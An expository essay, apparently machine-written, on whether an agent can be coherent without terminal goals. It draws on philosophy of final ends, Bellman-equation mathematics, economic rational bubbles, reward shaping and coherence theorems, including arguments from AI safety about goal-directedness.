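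In the chapter *Practical coherence*, Richardson (1994) denies that our norms form a pyramid, with all the support coming from a few self-evident principles at the top. If any of our commitments are self-evident, they are probably specific ones scattered throughout the system. Garver, who reviewed the book, explains that Richardson is answering the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who assumed that the judgments with the most authority must also be the most general. Richardson thinks they need not be. For example, someone might be surer that they should keep a promise to their sister than they are of any theory of promising.

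Garver gives two examples of reasoning about ends. Someone sets out to become a doctor, but finds law school more appealing as they learn more about medicine. Someone else wants their country to be secure, and through reflection comes to choose courageous deeds for their own sake. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson proposes that in such cases we make a vague end more specific in whatever way gives the best fit among all our ends. Suppose a woman wants to help people, enjoys careful manual work, and wants to live near her parents. She might decide that "helping people" will mean working as a nurse at the local hospital. All three goals influence her decision, although none has to be a means to the others.

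Goals can therefore fit together without being useful to one another. In a bare circle, A leads to B and B leads to A, and the agent wants each only for what it leads to. In the nurse's network, living near her parents need not do anything for her patients. It fits with caring for them because she can do both, and she may want to live near her parents for its own sake. Her other goals help to justify this one, but they aren't what she wants it for. Richardson's network can therefore contain terminal goals, and Garver says that the ends in Richardson's book are things people do for their own sakes. He compares this with Charles Taylor's point that a good life is good partly because it includes contemplation, rather than contemplation being good because it figures in such a life.

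One could also try to build a network entirely out of means. Suppose that eating, working, resting and seeing friends each help with all the others, and that the agent wants them for no other reason. If the agent lost one of these activities, it would still have a reason to do the others, which isn't true in a circle of two. But an agent that was indifferent to all four would have no reason to start any of them, however many links we added. A coherentist might answer that the agent values the pattern as a whole. If so, the agent presumably wants that way of life for its own sake and therefore has a terminal goal, even if it wants none of the individual activities for their own sake.

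Coherence also seems too weak to determine what an agent should want. An agent that wanted nothing would have no conflicts among its goals. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) raises the further problem that small changes in circumstances can radically alter which set of goals is most coherent. Someone who always adopted the most coherent set might never finish anything. The dissertation suggests that coherence needs some stability over time, and one way to get it would be to keep wanting a few things for their own sake.

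Richardson also has to say when deliberation stops. He thinks it doesn't have to stop at any particular point, and that the person deliberating decides when to close the question. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects to a similar move in Harry Frankfurt's early work. Frankfurt had said people can end a series of desires about their own desires by identifying decisively with one of them. Piper replies that we can't simply decide that no questions remain, and that a desire doesn't gain authority because we run out of stamina to question it. Her objection is serious if the aim is to justify our ends. It matters less for whether we have them, because people who stop asking questions too early may still want something for its own sake.

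### Final value that depends on usefulness

A thing might even have final value *because* it is useful. Besides the enamelled frying pan, Korsgaard discusses a mink coat. People who want one wouldn't exchange it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, but nobody would care about coats if humans didn't feel the cold. Kagan says the final value of Lincoln's pen might depend *completely* on the fact that Lincoln used it to sign.

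Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that these things can't have final value. On one common definition, a thing has final value only if its value doesn't come from the value of something else. His argument about the pen is short:

1. If the pen has final value, this is because it has instrumental value.
2. If it has instrumental value, this is because something else has value.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else has value, which the definition rules out.

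Tucker thinks the same problem arises for two other definitions of final value. One requires that it be fitting to care about the thing for itself, and the other that the thing add directly to the world's value. Tucker rejects the reply that final value only has to be *partly* independent of the value of other things, because nearly all value would then count as final. Even an ordinary knife would have final value, since it is useful partly because of its shape.

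The argument depends on "because" meaning the same thing in both premises. A defender of Kagan could say that the pen's usefulness explains how it came to have final value but isn't what anyone now values it for. Tucker would presumably reply that the pen's value still depends on the value of what Lincoln did with it, so on Tucker's definition it isn't final.

Tucker himself suggests that the pen has sentimental value, roughly the capacity to stir people's feelings. This isn't instrumental value, since an old letter can have it even if it leads to nothing else worth having. But it isn't final value either, because it is always value *for* someone. Tucker complains that his opponents infer what is valuable from what people value. The same distinction limits what his argument shows about motives. Someone moved by the pen may want it to survive and want nothing further from it. That person has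 a terminal goal, whether or not the pen has final value.

In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker offers a way to restate conditional values. He argues that only states of affairs can be goals. For example, we can aim to talk to a friend, but we can't aim at a friend. Suppose a friendship is good only if it makes both people happy. Tucker would say that the good thing is the *happy friendship*, and he warns against counting the friendship as a second good. We can describe the frying pan in the same way. The cook may want, for its own sake, to own a beautiful pan that works, which a broken pan would not provide.

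Philosophers often class instrumental value as extrinsic, because it depends on what a thing leads to. Dale Dorsey argues that it is a disposition. Roughly, a thing has instrumental value if it would tend to produce something good in the right conditions. Penicillin has this tendency because of its chemistry, even if nobody ever uses it. So instrumental value can sometimes be intrinsic, in the sense of depending on a thing's internal properties. If Dorsey is right, we can't define final value as intrinsic value, because that definition would count some mere means as ends. But his account doesn't turn means into ends or suggest that an agent could do without ends.

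### Taking up an end in order to have one

Having terminal goals, or final ends, is itself useful, and this may be a reason to acquire some. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009, first published in 1992) starts from the familiar picture in which a means gets its value from an end outside it, but he thinks means can also support ends. MacIver (2025) summarizes his view as the claim that we take on final ends for instrumental purposes, to avoid being bored. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a person could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to this would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied work. So we might have reason to adopt an end partly because of the activity it calls for.

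Wanting a thing for itself also makes it a better means in Dewey's account of schooling. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he says that pupils should at some point appreciate arithmetic "on its own account", because otherwise they will be less able to use it when they need it.

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) explains in detail how someone could adopt a terminal goal for instrumental reasons. His main example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to do *something*. She decides to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

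Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate need not want to be a surgeon only as a means to having a career. He loves writing, and he may have developed that love partly because it would help him get a job at a research university, but he need not stop wanting to write when he retires. Likewise, Kate achieves her goal of settling on a career once she settles on surgery, but she can still want to be a surgeon. If she had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue as soon as she stopped caring about prestige.

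This is different from learning to like broccoli for one's health. It may well be healthier to eat broccoli for the taste than out of duty. But the reason for cultivating the taste depends on still caring about being healthy, whereas Kate's reason for being a surgeon doesn't depend on her still looking for a career.

Schmidtz then extends the example into a circle. Settling on a career is one way of finding something to live for, and finding something to live for helps people survive. Survival begins as an instinct but becomes a means once Kate has things to live for.

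| Kate's goal | What it serves | How it serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Going to medical school | Being a surgeon | It is a means |
| Being a surgeon | Settling on a career | She *chose* it as a means, but pursues it for its own sake |
| Settling on a career | Having something to live for | It is one way of having something to live for |
| Having something to live for | Survival | It strengthens her will to live |
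| Survival | Being a surgeon | She has to be alive to operate |

Schmidtz argues that this circle isn't vicious, because its links are factual claims about people, and that it has no "loose ends", because every goal in it has a justification. But the table doesn't describe a purely instrumental agent. The second row explains why Kate *took up* surgery, while the other rows describe how her goals serve one another now. If we remove that link and follow the rest, every path ends at being a surgeon. Being a surgeon is therefore her terminal goal, even though she adopted it for an instrumental reason.

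Kate would be purely instrumental if she operated only to have something to live for, and lived only to operate. Schmidtz gives a reason to think this would fail. Her career gives her so much to live for partly because she is committed to it whether or not it does. Similarly, he says, achieving our goals makes us happy because we already cared about them, and a student who says she only wants to be happy sounds as if she still needs something to live for.

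This is a claim about human psychology. An agent that never got bored or lost the will to continue wouldn't need terminal goals for this purpose, though it might need them for others. Schmidtz speculates that organisms with no instinct except to replicate would be bad at replicating, and that this is why animals have separate drives to eat, survive and have sex.

One objection is that the wider goal of finding things to live for never goes away, so Kate might still be pursuing everything for its sake. Schmidtz answers by imagining that her husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as someone to live for, her devotion should end when he dies, and she should start looking for a replacement. She can't do this, though Schmidtz allows that she may in time want to find another husband. Her devotion continues, unlike the trip to the shop in Yudkowsky's story, which the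 driver dropped once it was useless. The case is persuasive but not conclusive, because a habit can also outlast its purpose.

Schmidtz also allows that finding something to live for may itself be a terminal goal. Most philosophers who write about meaning in life think meaning has final value, though one could hold that its value is entirely instrumental. Either way, Kate would have a terminal goal, because she would still want to be a surgeon for its own sake.

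Frankfurt thinks people can't choose all their ends, because nobody can ask how to live unless they already care about something. Schmidtz broadly agrees, but adds that the starting point need not be permanent. He compares it to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. An unchosen instinct to survive could lead someone to adopt ends that they later value more than bare survival.

It is less clear that Schmidtz can justify the circle as a whole. He says that justifying every link is enough, but a reason for each link can leave the whole unexplained, as with Priest's row of objects. He concedes that his argument has to start from a desire to live, or from another desire that can take its place, such as the desire to be happy or to avoid boredom. A person with none of these desires wouldn't look for anything to live for and so might never find a use for survival, and their indifference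 would be as consistent as Kate's enthusiasm.

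## What the mathematics gives when no state carries reward

Kate's circle of goals needed a desire to live, or something like it, to get started. With the Bellman equation, we can say exactly when a set of purely instrumental values needs such outside help. Without reward, the equation is V(s) = γV(s′), and an agent with several actions available takes the one whose results have the highest average value. Values that satisfy this equation everywhere are consistent, because each state's value comes entirely from what follows it. Whether any consistent values would also give the agent a reason to choose one action over another depends on whether it discounts the future and whether its goals form a circle or an endless line.

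### Circles with discounting

Suppose that eating (A) leads only to working (B), and working leads only to eating. Then V(A) = γV(B) and V(B) = γV(A), so V(A) = γ²V(A). With γ = 0.9, eating would have to be worth 0.81 times what it is worth, and only zero satisfies that. Longer circles give the same result, because a circle of k steps requires V(A) = γᵏV(A). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use this step in a proof about reward functions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that moves between states and earns reward.)

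A more general argument covers agents that face chance and choice, and any arrangement of states, provided the values have some limit on their size. Let M be the smallest number that no state's value exceeds, ignoring minus signs. Each state's value is γ times an average of other values, so it can't be larger than γM. Since M is the smallest such limit, M can't be larger than γM either. If γ is below 1, M must therefore be zero, so every state has a value of zero.

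Mathematicians call the equation a *contraction*, because applying it to two different sets of values brings them closer together. If an agent started out believing that eating is worth 1, and kept recalculating each state's value from the next state's with γ = 0.9, its estimates would fall to at most about 0.005 after fifty rounds. Priest's objects could all be active because each passed on its activity in full, but here each state passes on only nine tenths of its value, so the only possible arrangement is the passive one, in which every value is zero.

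Any finite list of values has a largest member, so this result applies to every discounting agent with finitely many states. Such an agent can consistently be purely instrumental, but only by being indifferent to everything. It might still act, perhaps by tossing a coin or taking the first action on a list, but its values would not rank that action above any other.

### Circles without discounting

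If γ = 1, the equations for eating and working both reduce to V(A) = V(B), which holds for any shared value, such as 5, 0 or −3. The agent now cares about something, but its values still can't guide any choice within the circle, because everything there is worth the same.

The same is true of any closed set of states (a group the agent never leaves once inside) if the agent can get from each state in the group to every other. The lowest value of any state in the group equals the average value of what follows that state's best action, so no action there can lead to a higher average. Since no state in the group has a lower value, every state that can follow this one must have the same value. The same argument applies to those states, then to the states that can follow them, and eventually to the whole group.

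The agent can have a real preference if there are two closed sets. Suppose one path from a fork leads to a life of eating and working, and the other to a life of sleeping and fishing. If both states in the first set have value 1 and both states in the second have value 0, the fork has value 1 because the better path leads to 1, and the agent takes that path. Every state satisfies the equation, with no reward anywhere. A third path that led to the first set with probability 0.7 and otherwise to the second would be worth 0.7. This is the expected-utility calculation from Yudkowsky's model, with a whole way of life in place of each outcome.

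These numbers look a lot like terminal values. The consequences of eating and working don't explain why the agent prefers that life to sleeping and fishing. The equation would still hold if the numbers were swapped, so something outside it must have set them. An agent whose only reward was 1 for entering the first circle would make the same choices. A closed set can also be a single state that leads only to itself. Its equation is then V(s) = V(s), which any number satisfies, and wanting a state because it leads to itself is hard to distinguish from wanting it for its own sake.

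However, no state in the circle has value independent of its consequences. If an accident made eating lead to sleeping and fishing, eating would be worth 0, whereas a reward for eating would be unaffected. The value of 1 belongs to the circle as a whole, and each activity has it only because it leads to the other. This is what the definition of a purely instrumental agent requires.

So whether the agent has a terminal goal depends on whether a goal has to be a single state. If a way of life can be a goal, the agent seems to have one, for the same reason as the coherentist who values a pattern of activities as a whole. This is probably the better description, since the agent can use its values only to choose between the two lives, and no consequence explains why one life is worth more. That makes the 1 and the 0 more like rewards, because nothing explains why one reward is larger than another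 either.

Another reason to be cautious about the numbers is that a value of 1 is a mistake if the agent's values are predictions of reward, as they are in reinforcement learning. The value is consistent, but neither life brings any reward. If the value instead measures how much the agent wants that life, it isn't a mistake, but then the agent wants the life for reasons unrelated to future reward.

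Without discounting, the agent may also never leave the fork if it can wait there as long as it likes. If the fork is worth 1, waiting another step is always exactly as good as setting off. The equation also allows the fork to be worth 2, because waiting leads back to the fork, which is worth 2. An agent with that value would wait forever, and it would want to wait only because waiting lets it wait again.

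### Endless lines

An agent whose states continue forever can have non-zero values even if it discounts. Number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, each leading to the next. The equation V(n) = γV(n + 1) makes each state worth 1/γ times as much as the one before, so V(n) = c/γⁿ, where c, the value of state 0, can be any number. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, state 1 is worth about 1.11, state 10 about 2.87, state 50 about 194 and state 100 more than 37,000.

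This growth is less strange if discounting represents a 10 per cent risk of losing everything at each step. The next state must then be worth about 11 per cent more to offset that risk, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. The investor who always wants a larger sum could value states this way.

These values can also guide a choice. Jenner and colleagues describe a world whose states are the integers. An agent at zero can go in either direction, but after that it can only move further from zero. If c is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side, the agent goes in the positive direction, even though it discounts and no state carries reward. The earlier proof doesn't apply because these values have no upper limit. As with the two circles, though, the equation doesn't determine which side has the larger c.

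To see what would rule such values out, put the rewards back in and apply the Bellman equation n times:

V(0) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(n)

The last term stands for everything beyond step n. In economics, the *transversality condition* requires this term to approach zero as n grows. The endless line violates this condition because the last term equals c for every n. Since all the rewards are zero, the whole value of the first state depends on what comes after step n, however large n is.

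If there is a limit C on the size of any reward, the total discounted reward can't exceed C/(1 − γ). Values that are expected totals of discounted reward therefore always satisfy the condition, and an agent whose values are predictions of those totals has to accept it. The condition is harder to justify for an agent whose values only measure how much it wants things. Limited memory isn't a decisive reason, because the agent could store the rule "the next state is worth 11 per cent more" instead of the values themselves.

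The same constant appears in the theory of asset prices. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a market in which an asset's future income justifies a price of 60. If cash earns 5 per cent, rational traders could also agree on a price of 60 + c × 1.05ᵗ at time t, for any positive c. They would pay the extra amount because they expected the next buyer to pay an extra amount 5 per cent larger. If the traders learn that the price can't go above 1,000, the only rational price is 60, because the extra amount can't grow forever.

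### Money and other assets that pay nothing

Money is an example of something people value only for what it leads to. A banknote pays no income, and people accept it because they expect somebody else to accept it later. Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, showed how this could work among rational people. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Economics*, present a simple version of the model in which each person lives for two periods, young and old, and a new generation is born every period. The model has one useless asset, which the old sell to the young.

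For example, suppose everyone gets 10 units of food when young and 2 when old, food can't be stored, and people care equally about both periods. Their utility in each period is the logarithm of what they eat, so they prefer to eat similar amounts in each. The asset could have a steady price of 4 units of food. The young buy it and eat 6, and when they are old they sell it for 4 and eat 6. They are better off than if they had eaten 10 and then 2, and every generation can do the same because there is always a next generation to buy the asset.

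But the asset could also be worthless. If nobody expects to be able to resell it, nobody buys it, and that expectation is just as consistent. The price could also start between 0 and 4, but it would then fall toward 0. For example, a price of 2 would be followed by 0.67 and then 0.15. People would still buy at those prices, because they have so little food in old age that even a bad investment helps them. The price can't start above 4. If it started at 4.1, it would have to rise to 4.56 and then 10.25, but the young have only 10 units of food to spend.

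Samuelson noticed that the equations didn't determine the price, and complained, "We never seem to get enough equations". Hirano and Toda (2024) quote this remark in *Rational Bubbles* and say that money circulates only if everyone expects people to accept it forever. Economists call the part of a price that doesn't come from the asset's own income a *rational bubble*, which Hirano and Toda describe as "speculation backed by nothing". A bubble exists exactly when the price violates the transversality condition.

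The series of buyers therefore can't have a known end. If people know that nobody will buy the asset after a certain date, nobody will buy it just before that date either, and the same reasoning applies back to the present. Dong, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?*, study a digital token that people hold only to resell. A sponsor pays to keep the market open, which is worthwhile for it only if it owns a large enough share of the tokens. If investors learn that the sponsor's share will be below that level from a known date, the price collapses on the day of the news.

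An asset can still have a price if its end date is *unknown*. Hirano and Toda also consider an asset that has some chance of becoming worthless in each period. If the asset in the food example has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, its price falls only from 4 to 3.68. If that chance is 20 per cent or less, the asset has no price.

The same distinction applies to a purely instrumental agent. If it knows what date it will stop and doesn't care what state it stops in, its last step is worth nothing, so the step before is worth nothing, and so on back to the start. This holds with or without discounting. An agent that might stop at any time but has no last possible stopping date could still have the growing values of the endless line.

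In 1985, Jean Tirole extended the theory of these bubbles to let people also invest in productive capital. In Hirano and Toda's account of his model, a useless asset can hold its value only if capital would otherwise earn less than the economy's rate of growth. People in such an economy have built too much capital, and the asset draws some of their savings away from it. Tirole also claimed that a bubble could be unavoidable for some assets that do pay an income. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, showed that this claim is false as stated. In their counterexample, the economy starts with so little capital that it keeps shrinking, and the asset is worth only the income it will pay. They proved that the claim holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the asset's income is small enough. The counterexample does not affect Tirole's results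 for assets that pay nothing.

Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, give a general condition under which an asset must have a bubble. The condition is that the asset's income grows more slowly than the economy but faster than the interest rate that would prevail if people couldn't trade. Without a bubble, the asset's value would become negligible relative to the economy, leaving people almost as if they couldn't trade. The interest rate would then be below the growth rate of the asset's income, which would make that income worth an infinite amount today, and that is impossible.

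One of their simplest economies shows how large the bubble can be. In it, the young earn 100 at first, their earnings grow by 2 per cent each period, the old earn nothing, and people save half of what they earn. The only asset pays 1 unit each period. The young have nowhere else to put their savings, so the asset's price must start at 50 and grow by 2 per cent each period. All the income the asset will ever pay is worth only about 31.5 today. The remaining 18.5 of the price depends entirely on resale, and no other price is consistent with everyone's plans.

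This result holds only if the asset pays some income. If it pays nothing, a price of zero is always possible too, so a bubble can persist but never has to. For an agent, reward plays the role of income, and a purely instrumental agent has none. It can assign non-zero values to states, but it can always assign zero to all of them and be indifferent.

Money is also weaker evidence for purely instrumental agents than it may seem. Everyone in Samuelson's model wants food, so each person's chain of reasons ends with eating, even though the series of owners goes on forever. The model is therefore a good answer to the claim that nothing can be valuable *as a means* in an endless chain, but it doesn't contain an agent without terminal goals.

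Bubbles are difficult to sustain when a single agent lives forever. If such an agent can sell a little of an asset today and never buy it back, it loses only the income from what it sold, so it should sell whenever the price is higher than that income is worth. Hirano and Toda conclude that bubbles need people who die or who face limits on what they can trade. However, this argument assumes that the agent wants something to spend the money on. A purely instrumental agent would have no reason to sell, so the argument doesn't show that its values are inconsistent.

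### Moving reward between states

An observer who sees only what an agent does may not be able to tell which states carry reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one can move reward from some states to others without changing which policies are best. Their method, *potential-based reward shaping*, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The agent gains reward for reaching a state with high potential and loses reward for leaving it.

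Almost all the terms in these extra rewards cancel when summed over a whole path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

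The table applies this to the trip to buy chocolate, with γ at 0.9 as before and a potential of 0 for the end state. The middle column uses potentials of 0 for having the keys at home, 0.9 for being at the shop and 1 for having the chocolate. The last column changes only the potential for having the keys at home, to 0.81, so that every potential equals the state's original value.

| | Original reward | Reward moved to the first step | Reward turned into penalties |
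|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the shop | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Buying the chocolate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eating the chocolate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying at home for one step | 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Going home from the shop | 0 | −0.9 | −0.171 |
| **Total for the whole trip** | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| **Total for staying at home forever** | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |

In every column, the trip is worth 0.81 more than staying at home, so all three agents buy the chocolate and eat it. The first is rewarded for eating chocolate. The second is rewarded for driving to the shop, and continues only because it would be penalised for turning back. The third gets no positive reward and only avoids penalties for leaving the best path. The agents behave identically, although it would be natural to say that they have different terminal goals.

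Yudkowsky's earthquake doesn't distinguish the agents either. If the shop has no chocolate, the second agent still gets 0.81 for driving there, but it then gets −0.9 for going home. That is −0.81 after discounting, so it gains nothing from the visit. If it stays at the shop instead, it gets −0.09 at every step, which also adds up to −0.81 after discounting. Shaping preserves the best policies however the world works, so we can't tell which of these rewards an agent has by changing what leads to what.

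In Marklund and colleagues' example, the designer changed the agent's behaviour because they rewarded the useful state without penalising the agent for leaving or staying there. A designer can reward a means without making the agent pursue it for its own sake, but only if such penalties cancel the extra reward.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against saying that shaping adds no reward around a cycle, because every step of the cycle may add some. For example, if every state has a potential of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, shaping adds 0.1 to every step. The paper also notes that potentials should normally be zero in end states. Otherwise, the final state's potential may remain in the total reward, and the agent could prefer one ending to another because of the potentials alone.

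*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what different kinds of evidence can reveal about a reward function, even with unlimited data. An agent's best policy is consistent with many reward functions, including all those that differ by shaping. Under a standard model of an agent that makes mistakes, rewards that differ by shaping still produce exactly the same behaviour, even though such an agent tends to make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward.

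Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour is more promising. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible pieces, including single steps, would reveal the reward for every possible step. The proof assumes that people judge each piece only by the reward within it, and that their errors follow a known formula.

The first assumption is doubtful. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, discusses an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and a program learned a reward function from their choices. The agent that pursued this reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there. Van Roy attributes this to people choosing clips partly for what they expected to happen next, which the program treated as reward. A possible remedy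 is to assume that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in, and to learn both from their choices.

### What indifference requires

Shaping can move reward around, but it can't remove an agent's preferences. Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions and that γ is below 1. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and let E[Φ(s′)] be the average potential of the states that may follow. Then the agent is indifferent between all policies, wherever it starts, exactly when some set of potentials satisfies

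r(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every state and action. In other words, its reward must consist of nothing but shaping.

The cancellation described above is one half of the proof. If the reward has this form, every policy has the same expected total reward starting from s, −Φ(s), so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

For the other half, suppose that the agent is indifferent, and let W(s) be the value that all policies share when they start from s. Pick any state s and any action a, and consider a policy that takes a whenever it is in s. By the Bellman equation, this policy's value from s is r(s, a) + γE[W(s′)]. But every policy has the value W(s) there, so

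r(s, a) = W(s) − γE[W(s′)]

If we define Φ as −W, this becomes the shaping formula. Since s and a were arbitrary, the formula holds for every s and a. The result also follows from setting one reward to zero in a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about which rewards share the same best policies. Jenner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that might face many different environments.

An agent that gets a reward of 0.1 at every step is a simple example. Its reward has the shaping form, with a potential of −1 in every state, and its total reward is 1 whatever it does. It has no more reason to choose between states than an agent that wants nothing, even though one could say that it wants every state for its own sake. Rewards can guide an agent's choices only if they differ in a way that shaping can't cancel.

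So if an agent of this kind prefers one policy to another, it must have some reward that no shaping can remove. An observer can then conclude that the agent has at least one terminal goal, but may not be able to tell which states are its terminal goals. This inference needs evidence of a real preference, such as the agent giving something up to follow one policy rather than another, because an indifferent agent still has to act and might do the same thing every time out of habit.

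The inference also assumes that the agent maximises total discounted reward over finitely many states. The agent at the fork doesn't discount, and the agent on the endless line has infinitely many states, so both can have preferences without any reward. But an observer would have trouble recognising such an agent as purely instrumental, because its behaviour would fit a terminal goal equally well. A reward for entering the first circle explains everything the agent at the fork does, and a reward for the first step in the positive direction explains everything the agent on the line does.

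## What theorems about coherent preference require

The Bellman equation defines value as reward plus the value of what follows, so it is poorly suited to describing an agent without reward. Theorems about coherent preference assume much less, because they concern only how an agent ranks its options, not why. If ranking options coherently required terminal goals, a purely instrumental agent could not be coherent.

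An agent with conflicting preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a little each time to swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and less money.

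Someone can have circular goals without having circular preferences. A person who eats in order to work and works in order to eat might rank the two equally, rather than prefer each to the other, and then nobody could take their money in this way.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, meaning options that give each of several outcomes some probability. The theorem has four axioms.

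| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Having no view about how two options compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | The circle of fruit |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Wanting A so much that any chance of it, however small, beats B |
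| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the rest of the two lotteries is the same | Changing one's mind because of something both options share |

People often violate independence. Many would rather have a million dollars for certain than a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options. Economists call this pattern of preferences the Allais paradox.

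Completeness is also demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in allowing gaps in an agent's preferences if the agent could fill them without violating the other requirements.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents its preferences, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate to tea and tea to nothing, and we assign chocolate a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a 60 per cent chance of chocolate, tea has a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and unit of a temperature scale, and only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter.

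An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies every axiom. Its preferences are complete, because indifference counts as a comparison, and transitive, because it ranks all lotteries equally. Continuity and independence hold because it has no strict preferences. Its utility function gives every outcome the same number. So an agent with no terminal goals can be coherent, but this one is coherent only because it ranks nothing above anything else, like the discounting agent whose states all had zero value.

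Some later theorems exclude a completely indifferent agent by assumption. The statistician Leonard Savage assumed as an axiom that the agent prefers at least one thing to another. He wanted to derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences, which is impossible if the agent is indifferent between all options. This is a good reason to include the axiom in the theorem, but it doesn't show that indifference is irrational.

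We can't conclude that an agent has a terminal goal just because it prefers some lotteries to others. The outcomes of the lotteries can be anything the agent compares, including banknotes, which few people want for their own sake. An outcome's utility measures only how much the agent wants it, whatever the reason.

### Whether coherence makes agents pursue goals

Some people in AI safety have argued that advanced AI will be coherent and therefore "goal-directed", meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagrees. Katja Grace (2021) sets out his argument and replies to it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

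For any behaviour, we can construct a utility function that the agent maximises. If a creature only twitches on the ground, for example, we can assign 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and the creature then maximises its expected utility. So we can't conclude that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense just because it maximises *some* utility function.

This utility function trivially gives the creature terminal goals, because it wants each twitch for its own sake. But as Grace notes, the creature could also be indifferent between all outcomes, and then it would have no terminal goals. It would twitch the same way in both cases. So a utility function that fits an agent's behavior is weak evidence that the agent wants anything.

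Grace accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but argues that coherence still makes some behaviour more likely. An agent can look coherent from outside while its actual preferences conflict. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 more than at the start, for morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it values, which gives it a reason to change.

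According to AI Impacts, such an agent would change only if it noticed the conflict, stood to lose enough to care, treated the loss as a reason to become coherent, and could alter its own preferences. Grace doesn't claim that the pressure to become coherent is strong, and she points out that humans still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

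Grace also guesses that an agent that removes conflicts among its preferences will usually end up wanting much the same things as before. If it used to be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will more likely settle on a price of 12 than develop an unrelated desire. Although an agent that was indifferent to everything would be coherent, she thinks this process would rarely produce one, which seems plausible.

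However, Grace's argument starts with an agent that already has preferences, and those preferences could be for means. The gym program might want its user to have money only because of what money can buy. Some defenders of the coherence arguments add that developers train AI systems to get results, which favours systems that care about results. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from coherence.

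### Consequences that are gambles

In 1954 Savage extended the theory to agents that supply their own probabilities. He thought it was usually a simplification to treat the outcomes in a utility function as what the agent ultimately cares about. He described a man choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his money. We could treat these as three definite enjoyments. But the convertible may be worth having only if the man gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and buying either car would be a mistake if illness in the family left him short of money. A more detailed analysis would therefore treat these apparent consequences as gambles.

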